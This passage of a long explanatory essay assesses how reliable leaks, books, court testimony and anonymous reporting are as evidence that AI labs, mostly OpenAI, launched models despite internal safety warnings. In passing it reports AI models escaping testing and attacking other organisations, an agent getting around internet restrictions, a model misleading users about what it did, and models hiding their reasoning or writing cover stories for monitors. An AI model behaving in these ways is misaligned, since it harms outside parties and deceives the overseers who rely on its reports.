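# The reliability of leaks, books, lawsuits and whistleblower accounts about AI launch decisions

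## What does it mean to say that a lab ignored an internal warning?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, journalists, former employees and litigants have accused these companies, OpenAI most of all, of releasing models over the objections of their own safety staff. The public knows of these disputes from news stories with anonymous sources, histories of OpenAI published in 2025, court files such as those of *Musk v. OpenAI*, and staff members' open letters, complaints and testimony to the US Senate. How much we can learn from these sources about a given launch depends on exactly what the accuser claims.

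A launch decision is the choice to release a model or feature to users, including in a limited test. An internal warning is a concern about a launch that someone inside the company, or a tester it hired, raises before the release.

### How a company decides to release a model

Details vary by company, but a model usually goes through testing and then a review body before an executive decides whether to launch it. The board of directors can oversee that decision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the industry's published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found accountability arrangements in twelve, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. This section uses OpenAI as the example because it has published its arrangements in some detail.

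Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the most serious risks, staff test whether a model is capable enough to need special safeguards and describe the safeguards they plan. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members and chair are appointed by the company's leadership. The panel, itself made up of OpenAI leaders, can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions, but it cannot block a release. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, decides whether to release the model, accepts any remaining risk, and may act without the panel's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the CEO's decisions. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that this would become an independent oversight committee led by the computer scientist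 Zico Kolter. The committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

A CEO who releases a model against the panel's advice has overridden a recommendation but has not necessarily broken a rule. Press accounts often treat the two as the same.

The policy also has a narrow scope. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A warning that a chatbot flatters unstable users would normally fall below both thresholds, so staff would have to raise it through another channel.

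The *Preparedness Framework* text dates from April 2025, and practice has changed since. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes one safety review before a model passes from research to use by staff and another before it reaches outsiders, and it names GPT‑6.1 Astra as a model the company held back. Many of the disputed launches happened between 2022 and 2024, so neither document can show what OpenAI's executives owed their reviewers at the time.

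The body that comes up most for that earlier period is the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), through which OpenAI and Microsoft jointly review certain models before release. Microsoft described it in a paper for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up the process in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crosses a threshold goes to the DSB before its first release or before "downstream deployment", meaning its use in a further product or service. For the review, staff document how they looked for, measured and dealt with risks. By the time of the summit, several models had gone through the process, including GPT-4. Microsoft then separately reviews its own product, where it can add protections such as content filters.

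A claim that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) never reviewed a model could mean that the model fell below the thresholds for review, or that someone skipped a required review. In either case, Microsoft's product reviewers may still have examined the product that users eventually received. Microsoft wrote its description for a government audience to set out its own good practice, and the passage on the DSB gives no example of a model that the board delayed or refused.

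### Five claims inside one

"They ignored the warnings" contains five claims, and each needs its own proof:

1. Someone raised a warning before the launch.
2. The warning concerned that launch, and it was specific about what could go wrong.
3. It reached a person who could stop the launch.
4. That person set it aside, and did not weigh it, answer it or order a fix.
5. The warning was right.

A dated email can settle whether someone raised a warning in time. It is harder to establish whether the warning reached a person with power over the launch, because that depends on the company's structure. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, for example, an objection could reach the Safety Advisory Group without reaching anyone who could block the launch. It is hardest to show that an executive ignored the warning, because a launch could go ahead either if she never read the memo or if she read it, asked for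 a filter and judged the remaining risk tolerable. In the second case she may have judged badly, but she did not ignore the warning.

Whether a warning was right is a separate question from whether the company ignored it. A company can ignore a mistaken warning, or consider a correct one carefully and still make the wrong decision. Harm after the launch shows that the person who gave the warning was right only if it is the kind of harm they described. Because of hindsight bias, readers who know the outcome tend to overestimate how clearly the warning predicted it.

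An accusation can be more likely false than true even when each claim in it is probably true. Suppose a reader thinks each of these claims is 80% likely if the earlier ones are true. The chance that executives received a specific, timely warning and set it aside is then about 41%, and the chance that the warning was also right is about 33%.

In an invented case, a tester at a chatbot company emails her manager in March that the new voice feature reads out drug doses to any caller who claims to be a nurse. The company releases the feature in April. In June a newspaper, citing two people familiar with the matter, reports that staff raised safety concerns before the release and that the company went ahead. The story is accurate, but the two people may not know that the manager passed the email to an engineer, who made the model decline questions about doses, and that the executive who approved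 the launch had read about both the problem and the fix. It is equally possible that the manager never opened the email and the executive heard nothing, in which case the company failed badly but nobody knowingly overrode the warning. The newspaper has shown that someone raised a warning before the launch, but a hurried reader will also believe that the executive knew about the problem and released the feature without fixing it.

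Testimony that directors objected to a launch can be mistaken for evidence that a lab ignored a warning. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, testified in May 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026). That is strong evidence that directors objected to how management treated them, but the quoted words don't describe any danger in the model or show whether the directors spoke before or after the release.

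### The kinds of source, and what to ask of them

People have firsthand knowledge of what they saw, heard or wrote, and secondhand knowledge of what they know only because someone told them. One answer can contain both. In a deposition (sworn questioning by lawyers before trial) in Musk's lawsuit, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said that the CEO, Sam Altman, had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. She also said she did not believe he was telling the truth. Her testimony is firsthand evidence of what Altman said, but that remark is only secondhand evidence of what the lawyers had decided. Establishing more would take the lawyers' testimony, their emails or Murati's own inquiries.

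Every claim also reaches the reader through a chain of sources. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) takes this exchange from another outlet's report of the deposition, so Altman's remark passed through Murati's memory, a reporter and a second writer before it reached the article's readers. A qualification can drop out at any step.

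A source is independent if its information does not come from another source already counted. Two newspapers that interviewed the same engineer count as one source. "Two people familiar with the matter" may be two colleagues who heard the same story from a third.

Besides asking whether a source speaks firsthand, a reader can ask when someone recorded the claim, who can check it, and what consequences the person responsible for it would face if it were false. The answers vary a lot by type of source.

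| Kind of source | Firsthand or secondhand | When recorded | Who can check it | Cost if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous report | Either, and readers often cannot tell which | Days to years afterwards | The reporter and editors, who know the names | Reputation and libel risk for the outlet; little for a source who stays hidden |
| Book | A mixture from many interviews | Usually years afterwards | The author and fact-checkers; readers, where notes identify documents | Reputation and libel risk for author and publisher |
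| Complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) | Lawyers' version of what the client knows or suspects | After the dispute has begun | The opposing side, as the case proceeds | Low, though courts can punish baseless filings |
| Exhibit (a document put before a court) | Often firsthand | Often at the time | Both parties, and the public if the court unseals it | High for forgery; none for an honest mistake by the original writer |
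| Sworn testimony | Both, sometimes in one answer | Often years afterwards | Opposing lawyers, through questions | Prosecution for perjury, if someone can prove a knowing lie |
| Open letter | Signers' experience, often in general terms | Usually after the events | Colleagues and the company | Reputation, and sometimes a breach of contract even if true |
| Company report | Firsthand on the company's own tests | Around release | Mainly the company's staff | Reputation, and penalties where the law requires disclosure |

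The table does not rank the sources. An exhibit such as an old email is excellent evidence that a warning existed on a certain date, but it may be useless for establishing how an executive answered if the answer was spoken. An anonymous source may have been in the meeting where the decision was made. Of the seven, a complaint deserves the most caution because its allegations are not yet evidence.

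Outsiders often cannot check claims about what happened inside a lab. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remains. An outsider cannot settle the matter without knowing who now does which work, and "disbanded" and "remains" could conceivably describe the same reorganisation. The company's denial deserves as much scrutiny as the newspaper's report.

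Better records should exist inside OpenAI. The company commits to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation on capability levels. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires it to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. These records could settle many arguments about launches, but the public mostly sees the system card, a report on a model's tests and risks that the company publishes, usually at release.

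On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements giving four outside organisations access to some of its internal resources, which begins to make its decisions a little easier to check from outside. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal. These first assessments concern models in training and internal use, so they will not re-examine past launches. The restriction on employee conversations also covers the evidence that would show who heard a warning and what they did about it.

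### How far one account should move a reader

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of one is equally probable either way and should not change anyone's mind, however vivid it is. If a reader starts at even odds that an executive set a warning aside, and an account is three times as probable if she did as if she did not, the odds become three to one, a probability of 75%.

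The same document can have very different likelihood ratios for different claims. An authentic pre-launch email containing the warning is close to conclusive evidence that someone raised the concern, since it could hardly exist otherwise. But it may have a ratio close to one for the claim that the executive set the warning aside, because it would be in the archive whatever she did next. A former employee's statement that "nobody listened" is only somewhat better evidence for that claim, because people who lose an argument after a fair hearing can describe it in much the same words.

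A company's bare denial of an embarrassing report is weak evidence that the report is false, because companies that did something wrong very often deny it too. An admission that damages the company is strong evidence that the report is true.

The likelihood ratios of independent accounts multiply, so two accounts with a ratio of three each have a combined ratio of nine. If the second person only heard the story from the first, the combined ratio is still three. Leaks are also harder to interpret because disputes that end in agreement seldom reach a reporter.

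### Why so much of the evidence concerns OpenAI

Most of the evidence in the chapters that follow is about OpenAI. It released the product that made the field famous, its board dismissed and then reinstated its CEO in November 2023, and Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival AI business, sued over its change from a charity to a for-profit company. The case also produced testimony about launches. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict does not settle whether any particular launch went ahead despite a warning.

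No comparable trial has opened the files of Anthropic or Google DeepMind. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta have themselves disclosed incidents in which their models got into real organisations' systems during evaluations. A shorter list of accusations against OpenAI's rivals may reflect better decisions, or it may reflect fewer lawsuits and quieter former employees. The number of accusations alone can't show which explanation is right.

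## How far can reporting from anonymous sources be trusted?

Most accusations about AI launches reached the public through reporters who had promised their sources anonymity. How far readers can trust a story therefore depends a good deal on work by the reporter that they cannot see.

### Before an unnamed source gets into print

An anonymously sourced story usually starts when an employee under a confidentiality agreement tells a reporter something and the two agree on how the newspaper may describe her. She will want a vague description, because a specific one such as "an engineer on the biology tests" might fit only four people. The reporter then asks how she knows, whether she has documents and who else was in the room, and asks the company about the claims. An editor reviews the sourcing before publication, sometimes with a lawyer.

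Several large news outlets publish rules for using anonymous sources. The Associated Press (AP) accepts unnamed sources only for information, not opinion or speculation, and only if the information is vital to the story and the reporter cannot get it on the record. The source must be reliable and in a position to know, and a news manager must know who the source is and approve the use. AP also holds the story while reporters look for a second source, except in rare cases where one authoritative person gives very detailed information. The *Washington Post* is less strict about the number of sources. It prefers two independent sources with firsthand knowledge, and a document can count as the second. Under rules that the *New York Times* adopted in 2016, one of its top editors must approve any story whose main news comes entirely from unnamed sources, and at least one editor must know who they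 are.

The editor knows an anonymous source's name, job and account of how they found out, but the reader often gets only "people familiar with the matter". That phrase could describe the engineer who ran a test, a manager who was copied on an email about it, or a friend who heard about it over dinner. A newsroom that follows its own rules should exclude the friend, but readers can't check whether it did.

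Two sources can be independent on one point in a story and not on another. In June 2026 The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Sam Altman had told staff in a question-and-answer session that OpenAI would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Two people who attended can correct each other's memory of his words, so the report is good evidence of what he said. But both depend on Altman for why the company chose a limited release. Similarly, when two people have read the same memo, their agreement shows what it contained but not whether its writer was right.

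Some of this doubt goes away when reporters have seen a document themselves. On September 29, 2026, the *New York Times* described emails that two OpenAI employees had sent to top executives, months before the company's models escaped from testing and attacked other organisations. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The Straits Times' reprint of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The emails can establish when the warning was sent, what it said and who it was sent to. The headline's claim that OpenAI ignored the warning is less certain. According to a caption in the reprint, executives told the employees that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. If that was their answer, they had received the warning and overrode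 it, which is arguably a more serious charge than leaving an email unread.

Some scoops come from the company itself rather than from a leak. In August 2026 OpenAI told Axios in advance that it was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra, and Axios published the news as an exclusive, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Readers of such an exclusive first learn what the company wanted them to know.

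### The week of tests before GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model that would power ChatGPT, in May 2024. In July the *Washington Post* reported, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush through a new testing protocol to meet the launch date. The protocol was the first version of the *Preparedness Framework*, and GPT-4o was its first big trial. The *Post* relied on three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." According to the *Post*, testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite employees' complaints, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

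OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, responded that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, whom the paper also left unnamed, said a week had been enough for the tests but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". The representative said the team had since resolved not to do it that way again.

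The representative's concession is the best evidence in the story. He had good reason to dispute the one-week figure but confirmed it, so readers can be nearly certain of the haste even if they know nothing about the three accusers. Whether a week was enough remains in dispute, and on that question the accusers were less alarming than the headline version of their story. Employees expected the model to pass, but complained that management had treated the protocol as an afterthought.

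He also said that in April he had told company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that time would be tight. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He said the team rehearsed the evaluations for several weeks, booked human evaluators in different cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. If this is accurate, leaders knew about the time pressure and planned for it, which makes it less damning that a party was planned before the results were in. The short time for reviewers to read the results would still be a weakness. But the account of the plan comes from one unnamed man speaking for the company, so it is less well sourced than the accusation.

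The story also quotes two named former employees, who make the general charge more plausible, but neither is an additional source for the week in question. William Saunders, a research engineer, spoke on a podcast about a pattern of rushing safety work to meet a shipping date. He had resigned in February, before the tests took place, so he could not have watched them. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the long-term dangers of AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety "processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He may well have meant GPT-4o, but he did not name it.

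OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card in August 2024, almost three months after the launch and a few weeks after the story. In the card, OpenAI rated the model's risk as low for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for autonomous action. It rated persuasion as borderline medium, which made the overall rating medium and allowed release under the rules at the time. OpenAI wrote that it had run evaluations throughout development, with a final sweep before launch. That fits an account in which earlier versions had been tested and the last round was short, but the card gives no timetable that would let an outsider measure how much the testing was compressed.

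The card supports the company on Held's other point. More than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions from early March to late June, so some of that work continued after the launch of the text features and before most users had the new voice mode. The card cannot show whether a longer final round would have found something. A clean result from a rushed test is weaker evidence of safety than the same result from an unhurried one, and OpenAI, whose haste was in question, wrote the card itself. The tests looked for catastrophic misuse, so they would probably not have caught the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to the same model in 2025. Users who later sued OpenAI have relied on the *Post*'s reporting, which supports a claim of haste much better than a claim of any particular danger.

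### From months of testing to days

Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) describes a broader claim that the *Financial Times* made in April 2025. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models, and that testing had become less thorough, with less time and money behind it.

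Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) describes the eight more usefully, as employees or third-party testers who had themselves been given "just days" for work that would normally take several months. They knew their own deadlines firsthand, but their accounts are weaker evidence about the whole programme, because an outside tester sees the days her organisation got and little of what other teams or automated tests were doing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), published the same morning, blurs this distinction. It describes a company that used to allow months and now gives days, as though the eight had described a single timetable for everyone.

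City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays the report that evaluators had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and now sometimes had less than a week. But when OpenAI promoted GPT-4, it described six months spent making the model safer, which included further training as well as tests. Some of the drop may therefore come from comparing a whole safety effort with one group's access to a finished model. The evidence that testing time fell is much stronger than the evidence for how much it fell.

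Eight sources count for less than eight independent accounts would. Colleagues compare notes, two testers from one organisation share a deadline, and a reporter who hears one complaint about time looks for other people with the same complaint. At the likelihood ratio of three used in the previous section, treating the accounts as independent would multiply the odds by 6,561, and nobody should be that confident. Eight people are still far better than one, mainly because it is hard to believe that they all misremembered how long they had.

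Outsiders can check some of the newspaper's other claims more easily. Testers sometimes fine-tune a model, which means training it further on specialised material such as biology data, to learn what a determined wrongdoer could get out of it. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder compared that claim with OpenAI's published safety report on o3-mini, a newer model, and found a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o on one biological task and none for newer models. The missing results do not prove that nobody ran the tests, but they are what one would expect if the sources were right.

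OpenAI disputed less of the reporting than its critics might have expected. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to automated tests that saved time. A former technical employee had complained that the company tested intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and then released a later one. OpenAI defended the practice rather than denying it, saying the two versions were nearly identical. When Obsolete asked about the story the following week, a spokesperson referred the publication to the newly updated *Preparedness Framework*.

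That update, published within days of the story, dropped a requirement to run safety tests on fine-tuned models, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", as Fortune (2025) reported. Other experts praised the update for its clearer risk categories and its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. The change confirms that OpenAI was moving away from a kind of test that its unnamed critics had called neglected, but it doesn't show how long any test took.

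The best later evidence on testing time came from METR, which tested o3 and o4-mini for OpenAI before their release that same week. METR wrote in its published report that it had done the work in a relatively short time and with only simple software around the models. This account might not be independent of the newspaper's eight sources, since METR's staff could have been among the outside testers who spoke to the reporter. But it means that the claim about short deadlines no longer rests only on unnamed people, because a named organisation has described its own experience and has to answer for what it publishes.

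None of this shows that a particular warning was ignored before a particular launch. One current tester told a reporter that the shortened schedule was "reckless". The number of sources does not show whether he or anyone else had told an executive the same thing before a release, or what the executive replied.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained on the record that the model had fallen short in staying within the scope of its tasks and in how it told users what it had done.

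OpenAI may have taken part in this story from the start, although people often describe it as a leak that the company then confirmed. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Jain spoke to the *Journal* itself. So does The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which adds that she told the paper the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the report does not name. If she gave those answers before publication, OpenAI was involved before the story came out. Unnamed people may have tipped off the reporters, or the company may have decided to release the news a day before its annual developer conference.

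The confirmation establishes that OpenAI held the model back, but several outlets reporting it do not count as several independent sources. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that CNBC also confirmed the decision and quoted a statement from Jain. Nearly everything reported about the reasons comes from her and the tests she was describing.

One reason to believe Jain's explanation for the delay is that it was damaging to OpenAI. The company had to say that its newest product had misled users about its own actions, and a company inventing an excuse could have picked a gentler one. But the explanation also helped OpenAI look willing to give up a launch rather than lower its standards. That was useful because, in the week before, the company had halted some training after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and officials were calling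 for closer oversight. Jain also said that training had made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on hard tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that a model would carry on without permission. A purely promotional account would probably have left that out.

Details changed as outlets repeated the story. In Ray's version, Jain said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) attributes to the *Journal* the narrower finding that the levels were higher than the predecessor's. A model can be more deceptive than the last one and still deceive rarely. The word "scrapped" also proved too strong, or at least premature. In a November 18 document, OpenAI described the decision as a delay to give itself more time to meet its safety criteria,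 according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). By then the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use.

The episode matters to the question of ignored warnings because someone with authority acted on a problem that safety tests had found. The public heard about it within weeks of the planned release. The press more often reports on staff being overridden, but this case shows that a company's restraint can also become news. It is unclear whether safety staff had to fight for the decision, since a spokesperson has little reason to describe any argument over it.

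### Warnings about models that are still inside

The most important leak of the following two months concerned unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 24 that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some wanted the companies to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones. Her sources also made the factual claim that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

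Accounts from two dozen people are ample evidence that the debate exists but poor evidence of how many employees share the worry, because a reporter who interviews worried people learns little about colleagues who declined to talk or had no complaint. Some of the material would also fit poorly with AP's rule against unnamed opinion. Calling executives "out of touch" is a judgment, and the fear that they will choose profits over safety is a prediction. The claim about hidden reasoning concerns a matter of fact, but the evidence for it is inside the companies. Inc. Russia likewise noted that nobody outside can assess the threat while the models stay closed.

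Neither company contradicted the report. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol a week earlier, but Exame treats them as distinct from the unreleased models in the dispute.

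The report has one advantage over the GPT-4o story because Mills published it before anyone knew how things would turn out. If one of these models is released and causes the kind of trouble her sources described, nobody will be able to say that the sources only discovered their doubts afterwards. It will count against the sources if the model is released and nothing happens.

In a second November story, The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, five people familiar with the matter told reporters that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's top leaders and board since before ChatGPT. Some staff came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals, and OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. The report is unusual in saying that the warnings reached the board. But they concerned the theft of secrets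 and lax access to code, so the report isn't about ignored launch warnings.

### Research on accuracy

Researchers have measured newspaper accuracy for decades, mostly by sending published stories to the people mentioned in them and asking what was wrong. Scott Maier's *Accuracy Matters* (2005), probably the largest such survey in the United States, covered 4,800 news sources cited in 14 newspapers. These sources found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories. Some errors were factual, such as a wrong name or figure, and others were complaints about emphasis. The method works badly for unnamed sources, because researchers cannot write to someone whose identity the newspaper is protecting.

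Kenneth Ahern and Denis Sosyura got around that problem in *Rumor Has It* (2015) by studying company merger rumours, which can be checked against later events. They collected about 500 press rumours from 2000 to 2011 and found that a public bid followed within a year for about a third of them. Experienced reporters and those with relevant expertise were more accurate, while vaguely worded stories and stories about famous companies were less accurate.

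A success rate of one third is low, but it understates how often the reporters were right, since two companies may have been talking before the deal collapsed. The rumours also predicted future events, whereas most stories about ignored warnings describe past ones. The *Journal*'s Astra story is closer to the merger case because it made a claim about a release that the company could confirm or deny, and the company confirmed it. Past events inside an AI lab have no equivalent of a public bid to confirm them, so a similar success rate would be very hard to calculate. The finding about vague wording and famous companies seems the most transferable, because OpenAI is very famous and "familiar with the matter" is a very vague description of a source.

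### Which of the five claims the stories establish

The previous section split "they ignored the warnings" into five claims. The table applies them to the stories above, except the one about security.

| Story | Raised beforehand? | Specific to a launch? | Reached someone who could stop it? | Set aside? | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Yes | Yes, but about time and not about a danger | Leaders knew that time was short | Partly: the date stood, with a fallback | Yes about the haste; no harm foretold |
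| Testing time, 2025 | Unclear | No, a general trend | Unclear | Unclear | Yes about shorter deadlines |
| Emails on monitoring, 2026 | Yes, in writing | Mainly about testing | Yes | Apparently, with a reply | Yes, judging by the later escapes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Yes, through tests | Yes | Yes | No | Untested, since OpenAI held the model back |
| Unreleased models, 2026 | Yes | No launch yet | Unclear | No decision yet | Unknown |

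Anonymous reporting usually establishes that staff were worried, and often what worried them, because the people who talk are the ones who had the worry. They tend to know little about what happened to a warning after they passed it on, as in the invented case of the voice feature. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so walled off that "I could never really tell what we had promised", or whether anyone had done it.

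Unnamed sources alone are rarely enough to establish that an executive set a warning aside. In these stories, the claim became credible only when reporters saw the messages or when the company conceded part of the accusation while defending itself. The company's reply therefore deserves a closer reading than the accusation. If a spokesperson disputes the word "reckless" but not the reported number of days, the number is probably right.

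## What do the 2025 histories of OpenAI add?

An author writing a history can take years, while a reporter covering a launch usually has days or weeks. The extra time lets the author go back to the same people after they have left the company and compare one launch with the next. Two journalists published histories of OpenAI in May 2025. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* tells the company's story as part of an argument that AI companies behave like colonial empires, taking labour, data and water from people with little power to refuse. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* is a biography of Sam Altman.

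### Who the authors talked to

Hao drew on "over 300 interviews with around 260 people" and a large collection of correspondence and documents, according to C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao's new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*. About 90 of the 260 were current or former OpenAI employees. Another 40 came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI, according to Hendrix's (2025) podcast interview with her, *Decolonizing the Future*. About half of her interviewees were from outside those companies, including Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI and Chilean campaigners against a Google data centre.

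Even these figures changed as people repeated them. Hendrix called the 90 OpenAI interviewees "executives". According to an automatic transcript on Coconote, the host of another interview called them current and former employees, and said Hao had interviewed them 150 times. The second description is surely more accurate. The difference matters because an executive is much more likely than an ordinary employee to have been in the meeting that approved a launch.

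Hagey conducted more than 250 interviews with Altman's family, friends, teachers, mentors, co-founders, colleagues and others, according to the book description in OPEX Society's *The Optimist*. That figure may count the same person more than once, and the description doesn't give the number of interviews with OpenAI staff. The book grew out of a profile of Altman that she and Berber Jin wrote for the *Wall Street Journal* in spring 2023, according to Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. She was reporting on him before the board dismissed him, when nobody knew which of his habits would later look important.

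A large number of interviews makes a book more credible as a whole, but it is little evidence of how well the book covers any one launch. Perhaps a dozen people at OpenAI knew what the reviewers of a given model had told the executive who approved it, and an author with 250 interviews may have talked to ten of them or to none. The two books also provide only limited confirmation of each other. Hao and Hagey relied on similar sources, according to the *Empire of AI* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article, so a story that appears in both may come from the same former employee.

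An author who was not in the room can rebuild a conversation from a recording, messages, notes, or the memory of someone who was there or heard about it later, and the quotation marks look the same in every case. The reader can treat the words as exact if an endnote cites an email, but if it cites only interviews, it is safer to treat them as an approximation, often made years later.

### With and without Altman's help

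Before either book came out, Altman posted on X that OpenAI had taken part in only two forthcoming books, Hagey's and one by the journalist Ashlee Vance. He added that no book would get everything right, especially when some people were "so intent on twisting things". CCStartup, which reposted an interview Hao gave to Mashable, identifies Hao as the author Altman did not name. Hao said OpenAI had promised for months to cooperate with her but never did.

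Hagey had access to Altman, the main participant. He is a firsthand witness to the launch decisions he made as chief executive, and the only firsthand witness to what he was thinking when he made them. Relatives and mentors are also more willing to talk to a biographer whom the subject has approved. But the subject decides which stories to tell, and the author has a reason to stay on good terms with him until the interviews are finished.

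Altman gave Hagey his time for *The Optimist*, but this does not seem to have softened the book very much, though readers cannot know what she left out. Publishers Weekly describes the book's Altman as "the ultimate comeback kid", but also mentions her account of how he nearly lost his job at his first company, Loopt, over allegations that he had helped former colleagues reverse-engineer a competitor's code. Her *Wall Street Journal* article, adapted from her research, contains some of the most damaging published claims about how Altman dealt with safety reviews.

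Hao once had access too. She spent three days inside OpenAI in August 2019 as the first journalist to profile the company, according to PBS's *New book Empire of AI investigates OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT*. OpenAI refused to cooperate on the book, so she worked from people and documents that the company had not chosen for her. That made it harder for OpenAI to steer her, but it also left her without the company's explanations. In the invented case of the voice feature, an author in Hao's position might never learn that an engineer had fixed the problem.

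Hao's argument also came before much of her reporting inside the company. She told Hendrix that she first wanted to show how the AI industry was becoming a new form of empire, and only later chose to build the story around OpenAI. An author with a thesis can still report accurately, and Hao says she talked to people who love Altman as well as people who hate him. But she had to choose among hundreds of episodes, and a launch that staff debated calmly and then approved would have done little for her argument.

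Altman's post is weak evidence against her book, as any bare denial would be. He wrote it before publication and identified no mistake. But OpenAI's refusal made it less likely that a wrong date or a misremembered meeting would be corrected, because the company chose not to go through its records with her.

### The launches

On ChatGPT, Hao could build on *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, an article she and Charlie Warzel wrote for *The Atlantic* in November 2023. It reported that OpenAI's leaders heard rumours in the autumn of 2022 that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and decided to release one of their own within weeks as a "low-key research preview". It also reported that safety teams pushed to slow things down after the launch, when the number of users had exploded and staff were struggling to stop abuse. The article is good evidence that rivalry influenced the launch date, but much weaker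 evidence that someone warned against the launch and was overruled, because the objections it describes were about how fast the product was growing.

Hagey's most specific claims about GPT-4 appear in her *Journal* article of March 2025. She reported that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three contested enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and the directors learned of it when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. The article also covers the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later model.

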